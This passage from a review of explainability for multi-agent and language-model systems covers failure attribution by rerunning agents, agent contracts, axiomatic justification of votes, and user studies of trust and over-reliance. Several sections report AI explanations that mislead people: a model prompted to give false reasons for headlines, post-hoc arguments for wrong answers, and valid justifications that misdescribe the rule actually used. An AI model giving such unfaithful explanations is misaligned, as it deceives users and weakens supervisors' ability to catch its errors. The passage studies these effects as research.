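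Shen and colleagues measured chances of success for single coding agents, but the calculation also works for a team. They restarted an agent from different points in 47 failed runs, an average of 331 times per run. They also asked four language models to find the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps the models chose. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest fall.

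The other steps may still be wrong, because a mistake that the agent nearly always makes causes little or no fall, as with Du and colleagues' similar measure for reasoning steps. The measure shows where a run went worse than usual for the agent, which helps in deciding where to restart it. When the researchers used their measurements to choose a restart point, the expected success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a language model had chosen did not help.

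Some failures have no step at which success becomes impossible. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures of the customer-service agent by replaying its changes to a database. In only 66 (11.1%) did a change make the goal unreachable. Most of the other failures happened because the agent stopped too early. If the checker in the warehouse had never replied, the team could have completed the task at any time, and the point where failure became certain would depend on when someone decided to stop waiting.

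### Testing blame by rerunning

The experts who labelled Who&When did not rerun the teams, and EMFA only uses a language model to predict how the corrected run would have gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that neither approach is enough to show what caused a failure, because a mistake in the log may have had no effect. They want researchers to restore the run to the moment in question, change only the part of the history that supposedly mattered, and let the agent continue.

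In the warehouse, an engineer could restore the team to the moment before step 3 and give the checker a correct report from the searcher. If the robot then reaches a suitable bay in most reruns, the searcher's mistake contributed to the failure. The engineer could then put back the incorrect report and tell the checker to compare it with the list, to test whether the safeguard could have worked.

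The apparent source of a message can matter as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which language models read identical false claims, presented as their own earlier thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims didn't appear to be their own thoughts. If a rerun changes both the author and the content of a message, it therefore can't show which change made the difference.

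Restoring a run exactly can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always matched each other. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored this too, every copy matched the original.

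All these runs ended with the same result, so comparing only successes and failures would have hidden the problem. The test used a fixed set of actions and no language model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change an agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restoring some runs without edits and reporting how often they match the original.

### Fixing the question first

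The 2026 ICML position paper *Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* argues that researchers should specify what an explanation is for before choosing a method. Of the 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems it examined, 65% did not specify who the explanation was for, and 76% set no numerical standards for evaluation.

The paper proposes two written specifications, which it calls contracts. A research contract states what needs explaining, who needs the explanation, what unit the researchers will change (such as an agent or a step), how good the explanation must be, what attacks or manipulation it must withstand, and how others can audit it. An agent contract states what each agent must, may and must not do, what counts as a violation, and who is accountable for it.

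A research contract would settle the choice of method in the trolley example. If a fleet manager wants to know which robot the team can do without, the researchers should use leave-one-out. If a designer wants to divide a shared reward, they should use the Shapley value. The contract should name the robot as the unit and also specify whether a removed robot is left out entirely or replaced by one that moves at random or takes the usual action, because the results depend on this choice too.

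An agent contract is more useful for the failed delivery. TraceElephant's definition already requires something like one, since under it the checker is at fault only if checking was its job. If the contract instead made the searcher responsible for confirming its own report, the searcher would be at fault given the same log. If the contract gave both agents these duties, both would have violated it, and the rules on accountability would be needed to determine who is accountable for the failure.

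Contracts are harder to apply to teams whose behavior is learned. The team in Harvest did equally well without its idle agent, but the agent broke no rule because nobody had told it how many apples to pick. Adding a minimum contribution to its contract afterwards would set a new standard rather than explain what the agent had learned.

An agent can also break a rule without causing a failure. If the searcher had correctly reported a bay with a charger, the checker would still have broken its rule by approving the bay without looking, but the delivery would have succeeded. An engineer can use the contract to decide which duties to examine, but has to rerun the team to learn whether neglecting one changed the result.

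## Explaining votes and other pooled decisions

Some groups of agents decide by voting. A voting rule turns votes into a winner or a tie by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the ballots can repeat the count and explain exactly how it produced the result. But someone on the losing side may agree that the count is correct and still want a reason to accept the result.

Reasonable rules can disagree about the same votes. Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, give an example in which five experts rank three wines:

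| Wine | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amarone | Third | Second | Third | First |
| Brunello | Second | First | First | Third |
| Chianti | First | Third | Second | Second |

The Borda rule gives a wine 2 points for each expert who ranks it first and 1 for each who ranks it second. Chianti and Brunello tie with 6 points each (the paper misprints this as 5). The Copeland rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. Chianti beats each of the other wines by three experts to two, so it wins outright. Both counts are correct, but they don't determine which wine the group should choose.

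### Deriving a result from accepted principles

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, describe a program that searches for principles which, applied to the actual votes, force a particular result. Voting theorists call such principles axioms. Four of them are enough for a simple case:

- **Anonymity:** exchanging the voters' ballots doesn't change the result.
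- **Neutrality:** renaming the options renames the winners in the same way.
- **Faithfulness:** if only one person votes, that person's top option wins. This is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups would choose some of the same options, the combined group chooses exactly those shared options.

Suppose three agents vote on whether to send a robot to bay a or bay b. Agent 1 votes for a, agent 2 votes for b and agent 3 abstains.

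1. Exchange the names of the two bays, so that agent 1 votes for b and agent 2 for a. By neutrality, the names in the result must change places too.
2. The new ballots are the old ones with agents 1 and 2 exchanged. By anonymity, the result must stay the same.
3. Only a tie satisfies both requirements, so a and b tie.
4. Agent 3 now decides to vote for a. By faithfulness, a would win if agent 3 were the only voter.
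5. Agents 1 and 2 together choose both bays, and agent 3 chooses a. By reinforcement, a wins the full vote.

Treating voters and options alike is enough to force the tie, but not the win. A rule that always declares a tie also treats everyone alike. In fact, the argument needs all four axioms, because without any one of them some rule gives a different result:

| Axiom left out | Rule that satisfies the other three | Result |
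|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Follow agent 2 if it votes, then agent 1, then agent 3 | b wins |
| Neutrality | b wins if anyone votes for it | b wins |
| Faithfulness | Always declare a tie | Tie |
| Reinforcement | A lone voter decides, but two or more voters always tie | Tie |

### How the program searches

The program creates a variable for the result of every possible set of ballots, including those where only some people vote. Three voters and three options require 342 variables. Each application of an axiom to particular ballots becomes a constraint on these variables. The program then adds a constraint that rules out the result it is meant to justify.

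If the constraints contradict each other, the axioms force the result. The program looks for a minimal contradictory set, one that stops being contradictory if any constraint is removed. The axiom applications in this set are the steps of the argument. The program must also check that at least one voting rule satisfies all the axioms involved, because contradictory axioms would justify any result.

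Boixel and Endriss tested seven axioms on all 216 ways three voters can rank three options. In 204 cases, one option beats both others head to head. One of the axioms, the Condorcet principle, requires such an option to win, so it justifies the result in a single step. But some people may consider it too close to a voting rule itself. Without it, the program could still justify the same winner in 168 of the 204 cases. In the other 12 of the 216 cases, each option comes first, second and third once, and the program could justify only a three-way tie.

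Finding all the minimal justifications for one result took 5 to 30 minutes. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss) introduced a more efficient method, which an online tool now uses for small votes.

Boixel and Endriss proved that one set of axioms can never justify two different results for the same votes, but different sets can, as with the wines. The Condorcet principle justifies choosing Chianti alone. Neutrality, reinforcement and the Pareto principle, which rules out any option that everyone ranks below some other option, justify a tie between Chianti and Brunello. This second justification splits the five experts into two groups. The first contains one expert who ranked Chianti first and the expert who ranked Brunello first and Chianti second. Both put Amarone last and rank the other two wines in opposite orders,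 so Chianti and Brunello tie. Among the remaining three experts, each wine comes first, second and third once, so all three wines tie. By reinforcement, the result for all five experts is the wines common to both groups' results, which are Chianti and Brunello.

### A valid argument for another rule's result

The program needs the votes and the result, but not the rule that produced it, as Boixel and Endriss intended. In one of their examples, a society's statutes prescribe a voting rule that many members don't fully understand, and a committee justifies the outcome using whichever principles the members will find convincing.

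Such a justification can be valid and still mislead people about how the decision was made. Suppose the warehouse software ignores agents 1 and 2 and always follows agent 3. If the agents vote for a, b and a, the software sends the robot to bay a, and the five-step argument correctly shows that a should win. But a supervisor who reads the argument will probably assume that the agents have equal votes. If agent 1 had voted for b, then b would have won with equal votes, but the software would still have chosen a. The argument therefore fails the behaviour standard of faithfulness as an account of the software.

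Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, call this "counterfactual deception", because implying that a different rule was used gives a false picture of what would have happened with other votes. Their example is a rule that chooses the head-to-head winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. If there is no head-to-head winner and an official tells a voter that the group used the Borda rule, the deception matters to a voter who wants the group to use that rule for every vote, but not to one who only wants the Borda winner to win this time. Tailoring explanations to each voter is also risky, because voters who compare their explanations may find that they were told about different rules.

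One safeguard is to check whether the rule actually used satisfies the axioms in the argument. The Borda rule satisfies all the axioms used to justify the tie between Chianti and Brunello, so the argument shows why the Borda rule, like any other rule that satisfies them, had to produce a tie. The argument does, however, leave out the arithmetic.

### Is a justification an explanation?

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) argue in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* that showing why a decision is good doesn't necessarily explain how it was made, since there can be good reasons for several different outcomes. The wine example supports their argument.

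On the other side, the vote count is already public, and a losing voter who asks "why?" may want to know why the result is fair. Boixel and Endriss call the steps of their argument an explanation because they show how the principles lead to the result. Even Contet and colleagues accept that full vote counts offer little insight. In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) distinguish a justification, which appeals to accepted social norms, from an explanation, which gives the system's reasons for what it did. This usage is safer because readers who see the word "explanation" are likely to assume that the argument describes the actual procedure.

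Contet and colleagues propose an alternative that depends on the actual rule, called a minimal support. It is a set of head-to-head results that guarantees the winner's place whatever happens in the other comparisons, and that includes no unnecessary results. Suppose a group uses the Copeland rule to choose among four candidates, which gives six comparisons, and a beats b, c and d. Those three results guarantee that a wins however b, c and d compare with each other, because a has three wins and every other candidate has at least one loss.

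Contet and colleagues found fast algorithms for computing a smallest support under five of the six rules they studied. Close votes may still need long explanations. In simulations of a related method, *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) found that the smallest explanation tended to be larger when the margin of victory was smaller. A minimal support also gives a losing voter no reason to accept the Copeland rule itself.

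### When a group's reasons contradict its decision

A group may also vote on the reasons for a decision. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, and by law the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
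| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge on a court is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court published the majority's view on each question, its reasons would contradict its verdict. Three agents could have the same problem when voting on whether a loading bay is free, whether it has a charger and whether to send a robot there.

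There are several possible responses:

- **Vote only on the premises.** The court then derives the verdict that the defendant is liable. Its reasons support its verdict, but two of the three judges disagree with that verdict.
- **Vote only on the conclusion.** The defendant is not liable, as most judges believe, but the court has no shared reason. A faithful explanation would have to report that one judge found no breach and another found no contract.
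- **Require more than two thirds.** The court can't then accept "valid contract", "contract broken" and "not liable" together. If fewer than a third of the judges rejected each statement, at least one judge would have to accept all three and contradict themselves. But in this case each statement has exactly two thirds, so the court decides nothing.
- **Separate two meanings of "and".** In *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), one kind of "and" requires a single majority that accepts both premises, and the other requires only a majority for each. The group can apply the legal rule to the second kind and conclude that the defendant is liable, even though no single majority accepts both premises.

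For votes on logically linked questions like these, *Structured Justifications for Binary Aggregation* (de Jong, 2025) develops justifications that show the reasoning step by step.

### Neural networks as voting rules

A neural network can also choose the winners from ballots, but people can't read the rule it uses. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three kinds of network to copy the Borda rule, the Copeland rule and plurality, under which the option ranked first by the most voters wins. The elections had up to 77 voters and 7 options.

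The networks matched the rules closely but often violated principles that the rules satisfy. One network trained on plurality chose exactly the right winners in 95.4% of elections but violated neutrality, which plurality always satisfies, in 19.5%. This network was anonymous by design because it averaged its representations of the ballots. The other two kinds of network often violated anonymity too.

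The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test because a network has to give matching results for 50 random renamings of the options in each election. If a 4.6% error rate applied independently to each renaming, about 90% of elections would contain a violation. The actual share is much lower, which suggests that the errors cluster in particular elections. Still, a justification that relied on neutrality would misdescribe this network even when the network chose the right winner.

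Adding renamed copies of elections to the training data didn't improve neutrality any more reliably than adding the same number of new elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success when they trained networks to satisfy axioms directly, without copying an existing rule. Their best network also averaged its outputs over every renaming of the options, which made it neutral by design. It satisfied five axioms at an average rate of 87.6%, compared with 86.5% for the Borda rule and 88.6% for the best existing rule they tested. It disagreed with each of the closest existing rules in at least about 9% of elections. A justification could truthfully cite this network's neutrality and anonymity, although the network's calculations would remain unreadable.

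### Do explanations help people accept the outcome?

Voting is part of mechanism design, the study of rules that turn the preferences of self-interested people into a joint outcome. Suryanarayana and colleagues' survey of the field gives the example of three housemates who share a rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If each takes the room they value and the first housemate pays the whole rent, nobody envies anyone. The first housemate gains nothing overall by paying $3 for a room they value at $3, but would also gain nothing from a free room they consider worthless.

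The explanation "nobody would rather swap" is unlikely to satisfy the person paying all the rent, since it would be just as true if each housemate paid $1. The survey describes a method that deals with this by comparing the chosen division with another envy-free one, to show that the chosen division leaves smaller differences between people.

Seven of the 19 works on explanation that the survey lists include user studies. In one study of rent division, people who saw only their own outcome considered it unfair, while people who saw everyone's preferences and outcomes considered it fair. In another study, explanations helped convince people that a division of money by Shapley value was fair.

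*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested explanations of voting outcomes on 465 people. Each participant played one of 29 voters choosing between three cereal brands. The higher they had ranked the winning brand, the larger their bonus, but their first choice never won. Some explanations came from a program that compared the brands on six measures, such as first places and Borda points, and cited the measures on which the winner led, starting with the clearest leads. People recruited online wrote the others.

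Explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred brand. The program's explanations raised both about as much as the human ones did, and they were better at reducing the belief that another brand should have won.

The study measured acceptance, not faithfulness. Participants never learned the voting rule, and the researchers picked the winners themselves. In two pairs of tests, they kept the votes the same but changed the winner. One winner led only on first places, and the other led on the remaining five measures. The program could therefore produce true statements in favour of either winner.

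Two studies of group recommendations found no benefit from explanations. Barile, Najafian and colleagues, in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, describe the design of the first, in which four friends had rated three restaurants from 1 to 5:

| Restaurant | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | A rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Highest minimum rating |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Highest total |
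| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Highest single rating |

Each of 399 participants saw a recommendation from one of five rules, with no explanation, a basic explanation of the rule or a more detailed one. They rated whether the recommendation was fair and whether the friends would agree on it and be satisfied. The ratings varied with the rule and were lowest for the one that chose restaurant C. The explanations made no significant difference. An earlier study had reported that explanations improved such ratings, but it had not separated their effect from that of the rules.

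*Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a second study with 288 participants and more complex groups, including some with a lone dissenter and some split into two camps. Explanations again had no benefit, and the best aggregation rule depended on how the group's preferences were divided.

In the restaurant study, participants saw all the ratings even when they received no explanation, so they could often judge the recommendation without one. They were also judging a dinner for other people. In the cereal study, by contrast, explanations helped people whose last choice had won and who received a smaller bonus as a result.

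## How people judge explanations

The cereal and restaurant studies asked people whether they found a group's decision fair or acceptable. Studies of AI systems more often ask what people think of the explanation or the agent, or test what they can do with the explanation. They measure four main things:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People rate the explanation | The supervisor feels they understand why the robot stopped |
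| Trust | People rate the agent | The supervisor is confident that the robot works well |
| Ability to predict | People say what the agent will do, and researchers check | The supervisor knows what the robot will do at the next crossing |
| Appropriate reliance | People accept or reject decisions, some of them wrong | The supervisor lets the robot go when that is safe and stops it when it isn't |

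Measuring whether people rely on an AI agent appropriately requires both the share of its correct decisions that they accept and the share of its wrong decisions that they reject. Someone who accepts every decision scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

### Satisfaction and trust scales

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a widely used set of questionnaires. In its Explanation Satisfaction Scale, people rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and helps them judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand the system, so a high score doesn't show that they actually understand it.

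Hoffman and colleagues measure trust by asking people whether the system works well, whether it is predictable and reliable, and whether they are wary of it. A high score is desirable only if the system deserves that trust. Their scale suits people who have used the system for a while, and they recommend repeating it during a study because trust changes with experience.

Thirty-five practitioners checked the satisfaction scale by judging which statements were essential or useful. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. They tended to rate the good ones higher, but the difference was not significant by the usual threshold (p < 0.08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test doesn't show whether the scale can detect a well-written explanation that is unfaithful.

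Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations help people understand the system better, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Later studies have found that each step can fail.

### Accurate explanations and accurate predictions

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the accuracy of an explanation affects people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. They showed 200 people graphs of random ups and downs, each with an added peak or valley. A simulated AI labelled a graph A if it had an added peak and B if it had an added valley. A heatmap highlighted the part of the graph that determined the label, but did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley there.

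For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting partly off the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right place | Predictions correct | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
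| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap, but the comparison between 85% and full overlap was inconclusive. Even with a fully accurate heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. When asked what pattern the AI used, nine of those 23 described the wrong one and two described none, so people can learn to predict an AI without being able to state its rule.

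As overlap decreased, ratings fell much less than people's accuracy. With full overlap, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. Nobody in either of the lower-overlap groups got more than 75% of the predictions right. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with people's accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmap was fully accurate, but mostly had almost no correlation with it when the heatmap was not. Ratings were therefore least informative about the people who saw misleading explanations.

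People can also answer more questions correctly without feeling more satisfied, as happened in one of the two studies of decentralised teams by Boggess, Kraus and Feng. In Winikoff's study of contrastive explanations, trust rose, but every system behaved sensibly, so the study did not test whether that trust was justified.

### Empty and false explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 psychology study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

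In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebo explanations with informative ones. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best age. One group also received an informative explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received a placebo, for example that claiming at 70 brings the person the most benefits in the long run. A third group received no explanation.

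In ten further cases without help, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 after no explanation. Informative explanations were significantly better than placebos (p = 0.0025). Compared with people who had no explanation, those who had read informative ones earned significantly larger bonuses (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073).

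Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but the evidence is mixed. They showed equivalence on only one of three rating scales, satisfaction with the agent, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). On the other two, they could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. Placebos also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. The study concerns how informative an explanation is, not how faithful, because the placebos were true and the test was about pensions rather than an agent's reasons.

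Earlier results also vary. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which placebo explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. In a study by Liu, placebos raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well a system performed.

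False explanations are a harder test because they do add information. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. Participants saw headlines from language models with different kinds of explanation, including some from a model told to give a false reason. When participants rated each response separately, their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation (p = 0.60), and most agreed that they trusted it.

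When participants ranked responses side by side, they placed false explanations below ordinary ones but above a response that contained no reason, only a claim of careful thought. Users rarely make such comparisons in practice because they normally see one response at a time.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the ordinary explanations matched how the model had chosen its headlines. Participants may have ranked the false explanations lower because the reasons made less sense for the headline. The study therefore shows that people can sometimes notice a deliberately false explanation when they have others to compare it with, but not that they can recognise a faithful one.

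### Over-reliance

In a 2021 study of more than 1,500 people, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. Accepting an AI's wrong recommendations is called over-reliance.

Later studies found similar effects with language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite 2025 work by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources, or when the model's explanation contained inconsistencies. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. However, Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

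### The false-trust study

Palod and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation help people notice a language model's mistakes, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't have solved the problems themselves.

Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

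- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 had written before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, written by another model.
- **Argument for:** a case for the answer, which the model DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards.
- **Arguments for and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also by V3.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

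false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

This is different from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which we can call W. Half of the answers were wrong, so the overall acceptance rate A is the average of W and the acceptance rate for correct answers, C. Therefore

W = 2A − C

For the argument in favour, A was 66.0% and C was 74.0%, so W = 132.0 − 74.0 = 58.0%. The same calculation gives W for the other rows.

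| Condition | All answers accepted (A) | Correct answers accepted (C) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | False trust | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

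In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust as they define it was highest with no explanation, and every kind of explanation reduced it. These figures don't support their conclusions that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to conditions at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group.

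The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows a different pattern, but it doesn't support the conclusion either. Compared with no explanation, the trace barely changed this share (54.0% and 54.2%) and the summary slightly reduced it. Only the one-sided argument increased it, by 3.8 percentage points. False trust still fell with the one-sided argument, because people also accepted many more correct answers. The trace increased acceptance almost entirely for correct answers, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides.

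The samples are too small to settle most of these comparisons, and the main results include no significance tests. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points compared with no explanation, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, even assuming independent judgements. Their 6.6-point lead in accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points.

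The clearest difference is that people accepted correct answers 14.6 percentage points more often with the trace than without an explanation, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This evidence is also weak, because it is one of many possible comparisons and each person's eight judgements are probably related. A study with four wrong answers per person would need roughly 180 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.3 points in how often people accept wrong answers. The existing results are therefore consistent with two-sided arguments being the best option, with the trace being equally good, and with neither helping people reject wrong answers.

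False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. With the trace, people accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same but the AI was right 90% of the time, false trust would be 0.054 / (0.675 + 0.054), or about 7%, although people would be no better at spotting a wrong answer. Studies should therefore report C and W separately.

### What people found helpful

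Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

Ranking these explanations by likely faithfulness would almost reverse this order. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided arguments from only the question and the answer, without information about how R1 had reached that answer. R1's trace may also be unfaithful, but R1 wrote it before answering. People similarly preferred generated rationales for the Frogger agent that cited things the agent could not see.

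People's ratings of whether a trace was helpful partly reflected how convincing they found it. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, but people may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

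### Ways to improve reliance

Two-sided arguments are promising because they give people a reason to reject an answer as well as a reason to accept it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a doctor could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses before deciding.

However, arguments against an answer can be weak. In the false-trust study, the argument against one correct answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, but found none in the solution. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was higher with two-sided arguments (64.0%) than with no explanation (47.4%). Among people who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was lower with two-sided arguments (61.5%) than with no explanation (80.0%). These groups are small, but the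 pattern suggests that unnecessary objections might make knowledgeable people doubt a correct judgement.

Stating uncertainty has helped with trust more than with decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. From a score of 70%, people can tell that about three in ten such answers are wrong, but not which ones. In a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, measures to discourage over-reliance on language models reduced it but did not improve appropriate reliance. That can happen if people become more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones.

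Another approach is to let people ask questions. Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer, a visual tool for asking a trained agent why it took an action, why it didn't take another and when it takes an action. They tested it on a taxi, a robot that stacks boxes and an agent that recommends HIV drugs. The tool improved trust and understanding more than text explanations did, but the benefit may have come from the pictures rather than the chance to ask questions. The answers also come from a decision tree that copies the agent, so they could give the wrong reasons for its actions.

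### Why the text is not enough

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they don't see the process that produced the decision. For example, a warehouse robot might give the message "I stopped because another robot was near" when it actually stopped because of a painted line. A reader could check whether another robot was near, but that wouldn't show why the robot stopped.

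Reasoning traces seem to offer more, because a reader can follow the steps. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps influenced later ones. They took traces for simple school mathematics problems and removed one earlier sentence at a time. If the removal changed a later sentence, the removed sentence had influenced it. Participants saw the later sentence, its replacement, and four earlier sentences, and had to choose which of the four had influenced the later one.

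In one trace about a man who runs sprints, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Most readers would expect it to depend instead on the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

The 80 participants each answered 50 questions and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right only 40% of the time. People were right 37.8% of the time on traces by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time on traces by Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing, so their intuitions misled them there.

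This test measures the influence of one sentence on another, not on the final answer. A sentence may also have no measured influence because it repeats information that the model can still read elsewhere, such as the sprint distance, which was in the original problem. But a reader of the trace doesn't know which sentences influenced others, and Levy and colleagues found out only by changing the text and running the model again.

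### Testing the effect of faithfulness on users

It is still unclear how much faithfulness itself helps users. According to *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. In that paper's pilot study, 33 people saw explanations of image classifiers. The explanations that best predicted the effect of removing part of an image also helped people most in predicting the classifier's decisions. But the pilot compared explanations from different methods, which can differ in more than faithfulness.

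A study of faithfulness needs agents whose reasons the researchers already know, either because they programmed them or because they confirmed them by experiment. Baer and colleagues had this advantage, but their simulated AI was always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also an accurate guide to the task. They suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and the accuracy of the explanation separately. With a robot that stops only for painted lines, the four combinations could be:

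| | Line and another robot: it waits, which is right | Another robot but no line: it goes, which is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "I am waiting because there is a line" | "I am going because there is no line" |
| Unfaithful | "I am waiting because another robot is near" | "I am going because the other robot is far enough away" |

The unfaithful explanations would probably get higher ratings, because they give sensible reasons. The faithful ones might even lead some supervisors to overrule a correct decision to wait. But they should help supervisors stop the robot when it is about to go at the wrong time. A study that measured only satisfaction or trust would not detect this benefit.

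The faithful and unfaithful explanations should have the same length and style, and a third group should see no explanation, so that researchers can tell whether unfaithful explanations are worse than none. Supervisors should not be able to see the crossing clearly enough to decide without the explanation. Researchers should also ask separately what the robot will do and what it should do. A supervisor who understands this robot would answer that, at a busy crossing with no line, it will drive on but should wait. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants in a housing task similarly estimated both the true value and the AI's prediction.
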